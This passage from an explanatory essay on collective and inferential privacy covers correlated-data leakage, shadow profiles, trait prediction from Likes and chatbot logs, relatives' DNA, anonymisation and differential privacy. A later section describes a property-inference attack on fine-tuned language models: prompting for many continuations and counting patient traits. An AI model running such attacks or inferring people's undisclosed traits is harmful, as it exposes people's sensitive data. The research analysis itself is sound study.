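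If only Alice shares, *C* is 1 and the leak about her is 0.5. If only Bob shares, *C* is 0.8, because his noise is independent of her trait. Even though Alice has shared nothing, the leak about her is then 0.8²/2, or 0.32.

If Alice now shares her data too, the platform starts with a remaining error of 0.68. The part of her data that Bob's data did not predict has a variance of 0.68 + 1, or 1.68, and a covariance of 0.68 with the part of her trait that the platform still does not know. Her data add 0.68²/1.68, or 0.275, to the leak. This raises the total to 0.595, less than half of which comes from her decision to share.

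The platform sets the price, so it only has to pay Alice for the additional loss caused by her own decision to sell. Suppose each unit of leaked information is a loss of 1 to her and a gain of 1 to the platform. If Bob refused to sell, she would want at least 0.5. If he sells, she loses 0.32 whether or not she sells too, so she accepts 0.275 for the additional loss. Bob reasons the same way about her. Each of them loses 0.595 and receives 0.275, so each ends up 0.32 worse off than if neither had sold.

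The data become cheaper as the correlation increases. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform can buy both users' data for 0.44 in total, less than the 0.5 it would pay for one user's data alone.

In the example so far, the platform gains exactly what the users lose in privacy, so the sale only shifts the benefit from them to the platform. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob value their privacy one and a half times as much as the platform values the information. The platform would pay each of them 0.41 and gain information worth 0.60 about each, while each would lose privacy worth 0.89. The platform would profit, but the three of them together would be worse off. With a correlation of 0.8, the platform would buy the data as long as the users valued their privacy less than about 2.16 times as much as the platform valued the information.

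A low price for data therefore does not prove that people care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues make this point against economists who infer such indifference from users' willingness to give their data away for little or nothing. They also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. As one remedy, they propose that an intermediary transform each user's data so that the data no longer correlate with other people's. Unlike anonymisation, this would hide information about those other people rather than about the person sharing the data.

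The result depends partly on how the model treats coordination. At a price of 0.4, Alice would sell her data if Bob sold his, since she would then lose only 0.275 in privacy by selling, but she would refuse if he refused, since she would then lose 0.5. It is therefore stable for both to sell or for both to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. Two friends could agree to refuse, but the customers of a large shop would find that much harder.

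### What the process still needs

A correlation of 0.8 might be realistic for some traits of identical twins, but not for most pairs of strangers. Suppose 1,000 strangers share their data, and their traits have a correlation of only 0.05 with Alice's and with one another's. The formula in *Too Much Data* then gives a leak about Alice of 0.048. A million strangers would not raise it above 0.05, because their data reveal only what they all have in common with her. Learning how she differs from them requires information about her in particular.

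The same is true of the 9,000 customers. If one of them pays in cash and has no loyalty card, the shop has no purchases to put into the model. Its best estimate of her chance of having the condition is 2 per cent, the rate among customers in general. Knowing that she belongs to a particular group could change this estimate. If 10 per cent of the people in her village had the condition, anyone who knew where she lived could put her chance at 10 per cent without seeing any of her receipts.

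Someone who does have auxiliary data about a person may not need much of it. Mühlhoff notes that the people who train a model usually collect as much as they can about each participant, because they do not yet know what will be useful. To apply the model, they may need only the few details that turned out to matter most. These details do not have to come from the person herself. For example, the husband of the woman who pays in cash may buy her indigestion tablets with his own loyalty card.

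## What has been predicted about people who disclosed nothing

Researchers can measure a prediction's accuracy only if they know the true answer, which makes people who have kept a fact to themselves hard to study. In most experiments, researchers instead take people whose answers they already have, hide those answers from the model and count how often it predicts them correctly. The result applies to people who withheld the fact only if the two groups are alike, and often they are not.

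### Friends and contacts

Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) collected the Facebook friend lists of students at Rice University in Texas in May 2008 for *You Are Who You Know*. They found 1,220 undergraduates in the university's directories, which listed each student's year of entry, major and residential college. They then gave a program the colleges of some students and hid the rest. The program put the known members of each college together and sorted all the students into groups with many friendships inside them and few between them. Given the colleges of only 20 per cent of the students, it placed the others with more than 80 per cent accuracy. A guess would be right about one time in nine, because Rice assigns undergraduates at random to nine colleges.

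The program did about as well with the year of entry but could not infer majors. Friends shared a major 2.3 times as often as expected by chance, but students with the same major did not form the close circles that the method depends on. None of these students had withheld their details, which were listed in a directory. Students could ask Rice to remove their entries, and those who did could not be included in the test.

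Later researchers asked what a platform could learn about people who had no account. When users upload their phone contacts, the platform also receives the names and numbers of non-users, and could estimate facts about them from their friends on the platform. Such an estimate is often called a shadow profile. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, tested the idea on 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a defunct social network that had numbered its users in the order they joined. They treated the early users as members and the later ones as outsiders, deleted everything the outsiders had stated about themselves, and kept only the outsiders' links to members who, in the simulation, had shared their contacts.

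A model trained on the members then sorted the outsiders into six classes that combined gender and sexual orientation. When 60 per cent of people were in the network and 90 per cent of those members shared their contacts, the model correctly classified 52 per cent of the outsiders who had at least one friend inside. That is a modest result, because heterosexual men alone made up 47 per cent of the users who had stated a romantic interest. The model did better than chance with gay men, who were 4 per cent of users, but it still missed most of them. It identified 9 per cent of those with about one gay man in every ten friends. A larger network did not measurably improve its predictions for lesbians.

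Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used the history of a defunct network in the same way and also predicted relationship status. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more of its users shared their contacts, and each change strengthened the other's effect. New members reveal little about outsiders unless they share their contacts, and those contacts reveal little if few of the people listed have friends on the platform. Garcia showed that platforms could build shadow profiles, not that they do, as Science News reports in *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used members' email contacts to infer which non-members knew each other.

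The Friendster researchers had to assume how many users shared their contacts. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, could observe this from tweet metadata, which showed who had used Twitter's phone app and so given Twitter access to their phone's contacts. For each person in the sample, they predicted the city where most of the person's friends lived, counting only friends who had joined Twitter earlier and used the app. Half of the predictions were within 69 kilometres of the true location, and 32 per cent were the correct city. Predictions from randomly chosen users had a median error of 6,309 kilometres, but this baseline is easy to beat because the users came from all over the world and most people's friends live in the same country as them.

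The researchers in these experiments simulated outsiders by treating members of the network as if they had not yet joined. All of these members had published the fact being predicted, so the researchers could check their predictions. On Twitter, even the list of a person's friends came from tweets that the person wrote after joining. Someone who never joins writes no such tweets, so a platform has to rely on the address books of people who know her.

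Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, conclude that a person's contacts can provide 95 per cent of the accuracy that anyone could achieve in predicting what the person will write. They studied the posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 people each user mentioned most. They measured how often sequences of words recurred and used this to calculate an upper limit on how often an ideal program could guess a user's next word, but did not build a model to make predictions. Extrapolated to many contacts, the limit was 60.8 per cent from the contacts' posts alone, which is 95 per cent of the 64 per cent limit when the user's own earlier posts were included.

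Much of this predictability has little to do with friendship. When the researchers replaced the contacts with random users, or their posts with random posts from the same hours, the limit was still 51.2 per cent, or 80 per cent of the full figure, because people write in the same language and comment on the same news. Real contacts added about ten percentage points. That is a substantial amount of information, but it is about the next word in a tweet, not a diagnosis or a sexual orientation. All 927 users were also active on Twitter, and the researchers identified each user's contacts from that user's own posts.

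### Traces that people leave themselves

Researchers can usually infer more about a person from her own auxiliary data than from her friends. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had given a Facebook app access to their profiles and "Likes", the pages and posts they had publicly approved of. The researchers condensed 55,814 different Likes into at most 100 numerical scores per person and used logistic regression to predict traits with two values. They trained each model on nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every volunteer had been in a test group.

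They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often the model ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it. Likes reached 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.88 for the sexual orientation of men and 0.75 for that of women, 0.85 for party preference, and 0.60 for whether a volunteer's parents had separated before the volunteer turned 21. For comparison, purchases of indigestion medicine reached about 0.65 for ovarian cancer.

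Fewer than 5 per cent of the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied mostly on weaker but more popular signs, such as a Like for Britney Spears, so a man who avoided every gay page could still receive a high score. But the volunteers had disclosed their orientation in the "Interested in" field of their profiles, which is where the researchers got it. Most of the other facts also came from profiles, surveys or tests that the volunteers had completed. Men who left the "Interested in" field blank may have had different Likes from those who filled it in, especially if they were trying to hide their orientation.

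Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people who had supplied both their Likes and the trait to be predicted. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can estimate many traits without a new training set for each one. In a benchmark by Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026), in *The Neighborhood*, OpenAI's GPT-4o was given single posts from the forum Reddit and chose the author's gender and one of five age ranges. It was right about gender 76 per cent of the time and about age 41 per cent of the time. A smaller model that the researchers had trained specifically for the task was less accurate on gender, at 72 per cent, but more accurate on age, at 66 per cent.

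Deleting what people say outright about themselves does not prevent such inferences. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed all explicit self-disclosures from people's conversations with chatbots and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download. They scored the results with F1, a measure that reaches 1 when the model makes no mistakes. It combines the share of the model's answers for a category that are right with the share of that category's members that the model finds.

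| Trait | Always choosing the commonest answer | Conventional model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

For gender and country, the model needed only the first 5 per cent of a typical user's messages to reach a stable, correct prediction. The gain over a conventional model was large for country and very small for age. This experiment comes closer to real withholding than most, but the researchers deleted the information after the users had written freely. Someone trying to hide her country might also avoid its spellings, holidays and prices. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what a language model can now infer.

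*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models could reliably identify the political alignment of forum users even from discussions that were not explicitly political. The models were more confident when posts contained politically charged words. These included "abortion" and "taxes", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", whose acquired political associations a writer may not have in mind.

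A high accuracy figure can also leave out how much people disclosed. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) treats exposure as the product of two rates: how often a conversation discloses something about a trait, and how often the inference is then correct. For sexual orientation, only about 18 per cent of conversations disclosed something. The first inference was correct in 93 per cent of those, so the exposure was 17 per cent. Mental health conditions had an exposure of about 92 per cent, mainly because nearly all the conversations disclosed something about them. This exposure is a serious privacy risk for people who confide in a chatbot, but it is not evidence that a model can detect depression in someone who never mentions their mood.

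*The Neighborhood* tried to show people what a model could infer about them. More than 250 participants used a simulated social network, believing that they were testing a new platform. They learned only afterwards that a language model could profile them from their posts, Likes and follows. Those who agreed received a report and judged its accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that the model was often right even about people who described themselves as protective of their data, and that it did better when participants had been more active. However, people may judge a plausible description of themselves generously, and the model's accuracy could not be checked for anyone who declined the report. *Beyond PII* (2025) mentions a general shortage of real-world data for testing such inferences. Researchers would probably struggle to fill this gap for people who want to keep the answer private.

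### Disease histories in another country

This problem takes a different form in the disease model that Shmatko and colleagues trained on British volunteers and applied to Danish records. The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1,000 conditions using health records* explains that the model, Delphi-2M, uses a person's past diagnoses and basic health information to estimate the probability and timing of more than 1,000 conditions. The Danes had not volunteered for the UK Biobank, but they had not withheld the facts either. Their earlier diagnoses were in the national registers, and the illnesses to be predicted came after the records the model was given. The researchers could then look up which illnesses had followed.

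The model's AUC, averaged over the diseases, was about 0.76 for UK Biobank participants whose records were not used in training. For the Danes it was 0.67, according to Live Forever Club's *A new AI model can predict how diseases develop*. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Some of the drop may come from differences between the tests, but the populations also differ. The British volunteers were mostly white, and healthier and better educated than average. The patterns did carry over to people in another country with another health system, but the model's accuracy among volunteers overstated its accuracy among everyone else.

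### Relatives' DNA

Genetic inferences can be much more certain, because inheritance follows known rules. Suppose a woman has never taken a genetic test, but her mother carries one copy of a rare harmful variant. The woman has a one in two chance of having inherited it. Suppose also that her three children take the test and that their father does not carry the variant. If none of the children has it, her probability falls to one in nine, because a carrier would have three children without the variant only one time in eight. If any of them does have it, she almost certainly carries it too, even though she has never been tested.

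The Icelandic company deCODE genetics has made this kind of inference about much of Iceland's population. *Large-scale whole-genome sequencing of the Icelandic population* (Gudbjartsson, Helgason and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers read the full genomes of 2,636 Icelanders. For another 104,220 people, they had results from cheaper chips that read only selected positions in the genome. Because relatives share long stretches of DNA, the researchers could match those positions to the full genomes and fill in most of what lay between them, a procedure called imputation. They then used Iceland's detailed genealogies to calculate the probable genotypes of 294,212 close relatives for whom they had no genetic data.

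These relatives had given deCODE no DNA, which makes this a much clearer case of non-participation than the Friendster or Twitter experiments. They had not necessarily refused, since many may never have been asked. The estimates are far more certain for someone with several tested children and siblings than for someone with one tested half-brother. The researchers used the probabilities to strengthen statistical comparisons between genes and diseases, where errors about individuals partly cancel out. But deCODE's founder, Kári Stefánsson, said publicly in 2015 that the company could also identify Icelanders with a mutation in the BRCA2 gene that greatly increases the risk of breast cancer. There was a national debate about whether to warn people who had never asked to know.

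Relatives' DNA can also identify the person a sample came from. In 2018 police in California identified a suspect in the Golden State Killer murders by comparing DNA from a crime scene with profiles that distant relatives had uploaded to a genealogy site. *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) used the genetic data of 1.28 million customers of a consumer testing company to estimate how often such searches would succeed. It projected that about 60 per cent of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. A database covering only 2 per cent of that population would provide such a match for nearly everyone in the population.

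The number of cousins people have helps explain the second figure. Suppose a person has 200 third cousins and each has a 2 per cent chance of being in the database. The probability that none of them is in it is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2 per cent. A match only narrows the search, however. In Erlich and colleagues' calculation, a third cousin leads to about 850 candidates. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles cuts these to about 365, then knowing their age to within five years cuts them to 33, and knowing their sex to 16 or 17. Investigators then have to examine family trees and other records.

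The person they find may never have submitted a sample to any database, but the search requires a sample of that person's DNA. deCODE's imputation, by contrast, needs only the person's place in a family tree. The 60 per cent figure was a projection for people of European descent, who were heavily represented in the company's data, and it does not apply to populations with fewer relatives in such databases.

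A court considered inferences from relatives' data well before these studies. In 1998 Iceland passed a law to create a central database of the nation's health records, which deCODE received a licence to build. The law presumed consent unless a person opted out. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir's father had died in 1991, and she asked the authorities to keep his records out of the database. She sued when they refused.

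The Supreme Court of Iceland ruled in her favour in November 2003. It held that she had a personal interest in the matter because people could draw conclusions about her hereditary characteristics from her father's records, although she could not exercise his right to opt out on his behalf. The court also found that the law did too little to protect privacy. The law relied on replacing names with codes, but the remaining details could still identify people, and it left too much of the protection to regulators and licence conditions. The database never came into operation.

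The court recognised a daughter's claim over records about somebody else, which she would not have under the usual idea of control over one's own data. But the reasoning is easiest to apply to close relatives. Guðmundsdóttir could name the man whose records exposed her and explain how, whereas a customer whose illness a shop has estimated from strangers' purchases could not point to any particular person.

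### Why accuracy over a group can leave individual predictions weak

The Fragile Families Challenge provides the main evidence that even a great deal of personal data may predict a person's life poorly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 families from a long-running American study that had followed children and their parents since the children's birth. The data contained 12,942 variables, collected by the time the child was nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They received the true outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and the organisers kept back others for the final test.

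The organisers measured success by R², the share by which a model reduces the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. R² is the same quantity as the leaked information in the example of Alice and Bob, whose traits had a variance of 1. The best models reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared error, a value of 0.2 means that the typical error is only 11 per cent smaller (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89), and a value of 0.05 means that it is less than 3 per cent smaller. The best models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables that a sociologist might have chosen.

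These families had answered questions for years, so a lack of disclosure cannot explain the result. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of them for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They concluded that some prediction errors came from events after the last survey, and others from circumstances that the survey had omitted or measured badly. Even with the right variables, a few thousand families may be too few for a model to learn how those variables combine. More data could reduce some of these errors, but not those caused by events after the children were surveyed at age nine.

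The contrast with Facebook Likes is partly due to subject matter, since Likes and sexual orientation exist at the same time, while the Challenge involved predicting the future. It is also partly due to the measures. An AUC of 0.88 means that, given one gay man and one heterosexual man chosen at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88 per cent of the time. This differs from classifying 88 per cent of men correctly, because the comparison depends on already knowing that each pair contains one gay and one heterosexual man, and nobody supplies such pairs outside the experiment.

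In Kosinski and colleagues' sample, 4.3 per cent of the men were gay. Suppose a company applies a model with an AUC of 0.88 to 10,000 similar men, and that the scores of gay and heterosexual men form two bell curves of equal width. If the company sets the threshold low enough to flag 80 per cent of the gay men, it flags 344 of the 430, but also about 1,970 heterosexual men, so only 15 per cent of the men it flags are gay. If it raises the threshold until it flags just 1 per cent of heterosexual men, slightly more than half of the men it flags are gay, but it misses three out of four gay men.

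Predictions of numerical traits are also more accurate for groups than for individuals. Kosinski and colleagues predicted volunteers' intelligence scores from their Likes, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the volunteers' test scores. On a scale where scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, this reduces the typical error to 13.8 points. An employer who used such predictions to choose between two applicants would do little better than someone who assumed that both were average. But an advertiser who reaches 1,000 people with the same predicted score can expect their real average to be within about one point of it, because individual errors mostly cancel out if the model is correct on average for people like them.

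## What anonymisation and differential privacy leave unprotected

Anonymisation hides which record belongs to whom, and differential privacy hides whether a particular person's record is in the data at all. The people who design these methods try to keep averages and correlations accurate because researchers need them. Those statistics are also enough for an advertiser who only needs a group's average, or for training a model that makes predictions about people who are not in the data.

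### Hiding among similar records

Removing names does not make records anonymous. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, cite an estimate that a five-digit postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87 per cent of Americans. The oldest formal remedy is *k*-anonymity, in which the publisher blurs or deletes such details until every record matches at least *k* − 1 others. Someone who knows a person's details then has at most a one in *k* chance of picking out the right record.

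Suppose a clinic publishes five records:

| Record | Age | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | North | HIV |
| 2 | 30–39 | North | HIV |
| 3 | 30–39 | North | HIV |
| 4 | 40–49 | South | Asthma |
| 5 | 40–49 | South | Diabetes |

The table is 2-anonymous, because every record matches at least one other on age and district. A colleague knows that Anna is 34, lives in the north and went to this clinic. He cannot tell which of the first three records is hers, but all three patients have HIV, so he learns that she does too. Statisticians call this attribute disclosure, as opposed to re-identification.

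One extension of *k*-anonymity, *l*-diversity, requires each set of matching records to contain at least *l* well-represented diagnoses. The clinic could do this by merging all five patients into one set, aged 30 to 49 and from any district. The colleague would then put Anna's chance of having HIV at three in five. But the table would no longer show that all the HIV patients were younger and lived in the north, which a health authority might need to know.

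A set of matching records can also reveal information when its diagnoses are varied. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez describe a dataset in which 1 per cent of people have a disease. A set in which half have it is as diverse as possible, but knowing that someone is in that set raises their estimated chance of being ill from 1 to 50 per cent. A stricter rule, *t*-closeness, limits how far the mix of diagnoses in each set may differ from the mix in the whole dataset. If the publisher allowed no difference, the colleague would learn nothing about Anna from her age and district. But nobody could use the table to train a model that predicts diagnoses from age and district either, because the publisher would have removed the correlation.

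### Adding noise

A publisher cannot avoid these problems by releasing only totals, as Dwork and Roth (2013) show in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Suppose Mr X is in a medical database. Someone asks how many people in it carry the sickle-cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. Both answers describe a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

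Differential privacy prevents this by making the answers slightly random. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) defines it as follows. A randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε brings this factor closer to 1 and gives stronger protection.

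Suppose the hypothetical loyalty-card study had 100,000 volunteers instead of 1,000, with the same rates of illness. The buying pattern would then appear in 1,600 patients and 4,900 healthy volunteers. Before publishing these counts, the researchers add a random number to each, drawn from a Laplace distribution. This distribution is symmetrical around zero, and values become exponentially rarer the further they are from it. With a scale of 10, the random number lies between −30 and 30 about 95 per cent of the time.

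One volunteer can change only one of the counts, and only by one. Suppose the researchers publish 1,605 as the number of patients with the pattern. That is 5 away from the true count of 1,600 and 6 away from 1,599, the count without one particular patient. The published number is therefore e^0.1, or 1.105, times as probable with her record as without it. No other result gives a larger ratio, so ε is 0.1. Even someone who knew everybody else's record and began 50 per cent sure that hers was in the data could become at most 52.5 per cent sure.

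The noise hardly changes the estimate for strangers. Without noise, a customer who shows the pattern has a 24.6 per cent probability of being ill (1,600/6,500). If the noise added 30 to the count of patients and took 30 from the count of healthy volunteers, the figure would be 25.1 per cent. The reverse would give 24.2 per cent. Chance in the choice of volunteers matters more, since it leaves a margin of about one percentage point either way even without noise.

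The same noise would have ruined the study with 1,000 volunteers, because it could easily turn 16 patients into 5 or 30. The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change a count, not on how many people the count covers, so differential privacy hides facts based on a few records but preserves those based on many.

### Why no useful statistic can protect everyone

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius set a more ambitious goal, that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. This goal would cover even people who had contributed no data.

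Dwork uses a deliberately artificial example to show why no useful database can guarantee that access to it will reveal nothing new about any individual. Suppose Terry Gross's exact height is a secret, and an observer knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once a database supplies that average, the observer can work out her height, whether or not she is in the database.

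Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that the difficulty is general. People learn something from a useful database that they could not have predicted, and someone with the right outside information can combine the two to discover a secret about a person, as with the average height. Encryption avoids this problem because only the intended reader has the key, whereas honest researchers and snoops read the same published statistics. The proof concerns what some observer might know, so it does not mean that every statistic exposes everybody.

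In the case of the neighbour with the loyalty card, however, the shop already has the outside information it needs, namely her purchases.

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's goal with a comparison between what happens to a person who takes part in a study and what would happen if they stayed out. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates this with Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so Dwork attributes the harm to the finding, not to her participation. The finding also helps Mary, who joins a programme to stop smoking.

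Dwork and Roth conclude that such a study has not leaked the smoker's information, even though others now know more about him. This conclusion depends on a choice about what to protect, which no theorem requires. Someone who thinks a prediction can violate privacy can accept the mathematics and still say that the definition omits a kind of privacy loss.

### "Group privacy" as a mathematical term

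Computer scientists use "group privacy" much more narrowly than philosophers and lawyers do. In differential privacy, it means the protection a procedure gives to several people's records at once. If removing one record changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, removing *k* records changes it by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε), because the factor multiplies with each record.

At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.6 for a family of five, 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for 100, which is hardly a limit. Dwork expects this weakening, since the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. To protect 100 people together as well as ε = 0.1 protects one person, the researchers would have to reduce ε to 0.001 and use noise with a scale of 1,000. That would often shift the count of 1,600 patients by more than half, so the study would lose most of its value.

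The *k* people in this calculation can be any participants, such as a family, the residents of one street or 100 people with nothing in common. The guarantee covers only what their records add to the result. An ethical claim to group privacy may come from a First Nation that objects to a study's conclusions about it, or from people whom a model has classified together. Most members of such groups may have no records in the data. If 20 members of a community of 2,000 joined a study, the guarantee could conceal the contribution of all 20, but it would not protect the other 1,980 if the rest of the study's data supported the same conclusion about the community.

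### A map without names

A well-known case of exposure through aggregates alone is the world map that the fitness company Strava published in November 2017. Roads and paths glowed more brightly the more Strava's users had run or cycled there. The map combined about a billion activities, contained no names and left out activities users had marked private. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed military bases in countries such as Afghanistan and Syria. Few local people there used the app, so foreign soldiers' exercise routes stood out against a dark background.

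People could use Strava's map to find bases without identifying a single runner. The map also put at risk soldiers who had never used Strava, because they lived on the same bases and might use the same paths. The harm was a security risk rather than a documented attack, but it was serious enough that in August 2018 the US Department of Defense banned personnel from using location-tracking features on their devices in operational areas.

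Differential privacy could have hidden a route that only one soldier ran, but only if the noise covered his whole history, since a man who runs the same loop every day leaves hundreds of traces. Hiding a base with 100 regular runners would have required enough noise to protect all of them together, which would also have erased many quiet country paths from the map.

### Recovering the properties of a training set

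A model may reveal facts about a group even if the company that trained it publishes no records or totals. In property inference, also called distribution inference, someone uses a trained model to estimate a property of its whole training set, such as the share of patients with HIV. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, note that such attacks are hard to distinguish from the ordinary purpose of machine learning, which is to capture the statistical properties of a population.

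Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this on language models they had trained further on patient-doctor conversations. For one test, they prepared sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were women. The simpler of their two attacks requires no access to the model's parameters. The attacker enters an opening such as "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question", has the model write thousands of continuations, and counts how many describe a woman.

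When the researchers trained the language model Llama-3 to reproduce both sides of the conversation between doctor and patient, the estimates of the proportion of women were off by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average. When they trained it to write only the doctor's answers, the same attack was off by about 6 to 24 points, because patients usually reveal their gender in their own messages. A more demanding attack reduced these errors to between 7 and 11 points. The attacker trained dozens of similar models on data with known proportions of women and learned how the proportion affected the words in their output.

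The researchers also tried to recover how common certain diagnoses were in a set of 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders appeared in 5.1 per cent of them, and the simpler attack on the Llama-3 model trained on both sides of the conversations came within 0.63 percentage points of this figure. Llama-3 without this extra training gave an estimate 3.45 points off, so the attack had extracted some information from the new data. The attack did much worse on childbirth, missing the true share of 10.6 per cent by 4.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier safety training made it less likely to write about pregnancy and abortion.

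Differential privacy does little to stop an attacker from estimating what share of the texts in a dataset have a sensitive property. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), in *QuanText*, trained one language model with differential privacy and used another differentially private method to generate artificial texts, with ε between 1 and 4. An attacker could still estimate this share with little error from either the model or the artificial texts. The noise that protects individual records is as likely to push a result up as down, so over thousands of records it mostly cancels out.

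### How much these attacks matter

Some researchers doubt that attacks on models threaten privacy in practice. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it reveals a general property of a dataset rather than a fact about any one person. One of his examples of such a property, taken from earlier research, is whether a classifier's training images were noisy. He makes an exception for systems in which each phone trains a model on its owner's data, because a property of that data is also a fact about the owner.

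Domingo-Ferrer's argument is convincing for noisy images, but less so for Huang and colleagues' example of a hospital that keeps its share of HIV patients confidential to prevent stigma. If the hospital serves one small community, revealing a high share could damage the reputation of everyone who lives there, including people who have never been patients. Domingo-Ferrer could reply that this is a problem of confidentiality or discrimination, not privacy. The disagreement would then be about whether people can have privacy as members of a group, which better experiments would not settle.

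Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, examine attacks that try to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. They set five conditions for a serious threat. Membership must reveal something sensitive with certainty. The model must work about as well on new data as on its training data, and be accurate enough to use. The attack must be reliable and require only reasonable resources. They conclude that existing attacks on realistic models and datasets do not meet these conditions.

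Reliable attacks are hard to achieve because members of the training data are usually rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people were in the training data, and an attack correctly flags 5 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the others. It flags 50 members and nine non-members, so 85 per cent of the people it flags are members. Jebreel and colleagues require 95 per cent, which is a high standard, since an insurer or employer may act on much weaker evidence. But they have good reason to warn that results from laboratory attacks can exaggerate the danger to participants.

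If they are right, the volunteers in a loyalty-card study face less risk from a published model than many experiments suggest. The neighbour is no safer, because a shop can predict things about her without attacking the model. A model that has learned general patterns instead of memorising individual records reveals less about the volunteers but makes better predictions about the neighbour.

The dispute matters because protection can make a model less accurate. Domingo-Ferrer reports that differential privacy with a meaningful ε can cause double-digit drops in accuracy, so organisations often choose a much larger value. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (Lu and Sridharan, 2026) cites deployments with ε as high as 20, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 485 million. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules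 out a large one. In 2025 NIST, the American standards institute, completed guidelines to help buyers judge privacy claims, such as a vendor's promise that its software makes re-identification impossible.

### Measuring what people lose together

Lu and Sridharan propose a measure that accounts for what an attacker already knows. They imagine that part of a dataset has leaked, perhaps because one of several servers was badly secured. An algorithm then publishes a result based on the whole dataset. The algorithm's predictability is how much the result improves the attacker's best guess about a sensitive fact, averaged over the people whose records did not leak.

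Suppose a dataset covers 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom smoke. Half of the records leak, and they include only 5,000 smokers. An attacker who assumes this half is typical would estimate a 10 per cent chance that anyone else in the dataset smokes. The data holder then publishes the total number of smokers with Laplace noise of scale 10. The attacker subtracts the 5,000 known smokers and learns that about 15,000 of the other 50,000 people smoke, or 30 per cent. The expected squared error of the attacker's guess about any one of them falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The published total satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.1, and nobody can tell from it whether a particular person smokes, but the attacker has learned much about the 50,000 as a group.

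Lu and Sridharan prove that differential privacy doesn't imply low predictability, or the reverse. A procedure can have a very small ε, which shrinks further as the dataset grows, and still have high predictability, while one with very low predictability may not be differentially private at all. Their measure also differs from group privacy in the mathematical sense. If the leaked half were a random sample, it would already show that about 20 per cent of people smoke, so publishing the total would add almost nothing. Predictability would be low, even though the total would still depend heavily on the records that had not leaked.

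This makes the measure useful for judging a new release after a breach, but a low score may mean only that the attacker already knew the sensitive fact. The measure also covers only people in the dataset. Lu and Sridharan show how to apply it to a chosen subgroup of them, such as the patients from one town, but this still excludes the neighbour, who has no record in the data.

### Defences for groups and their cost

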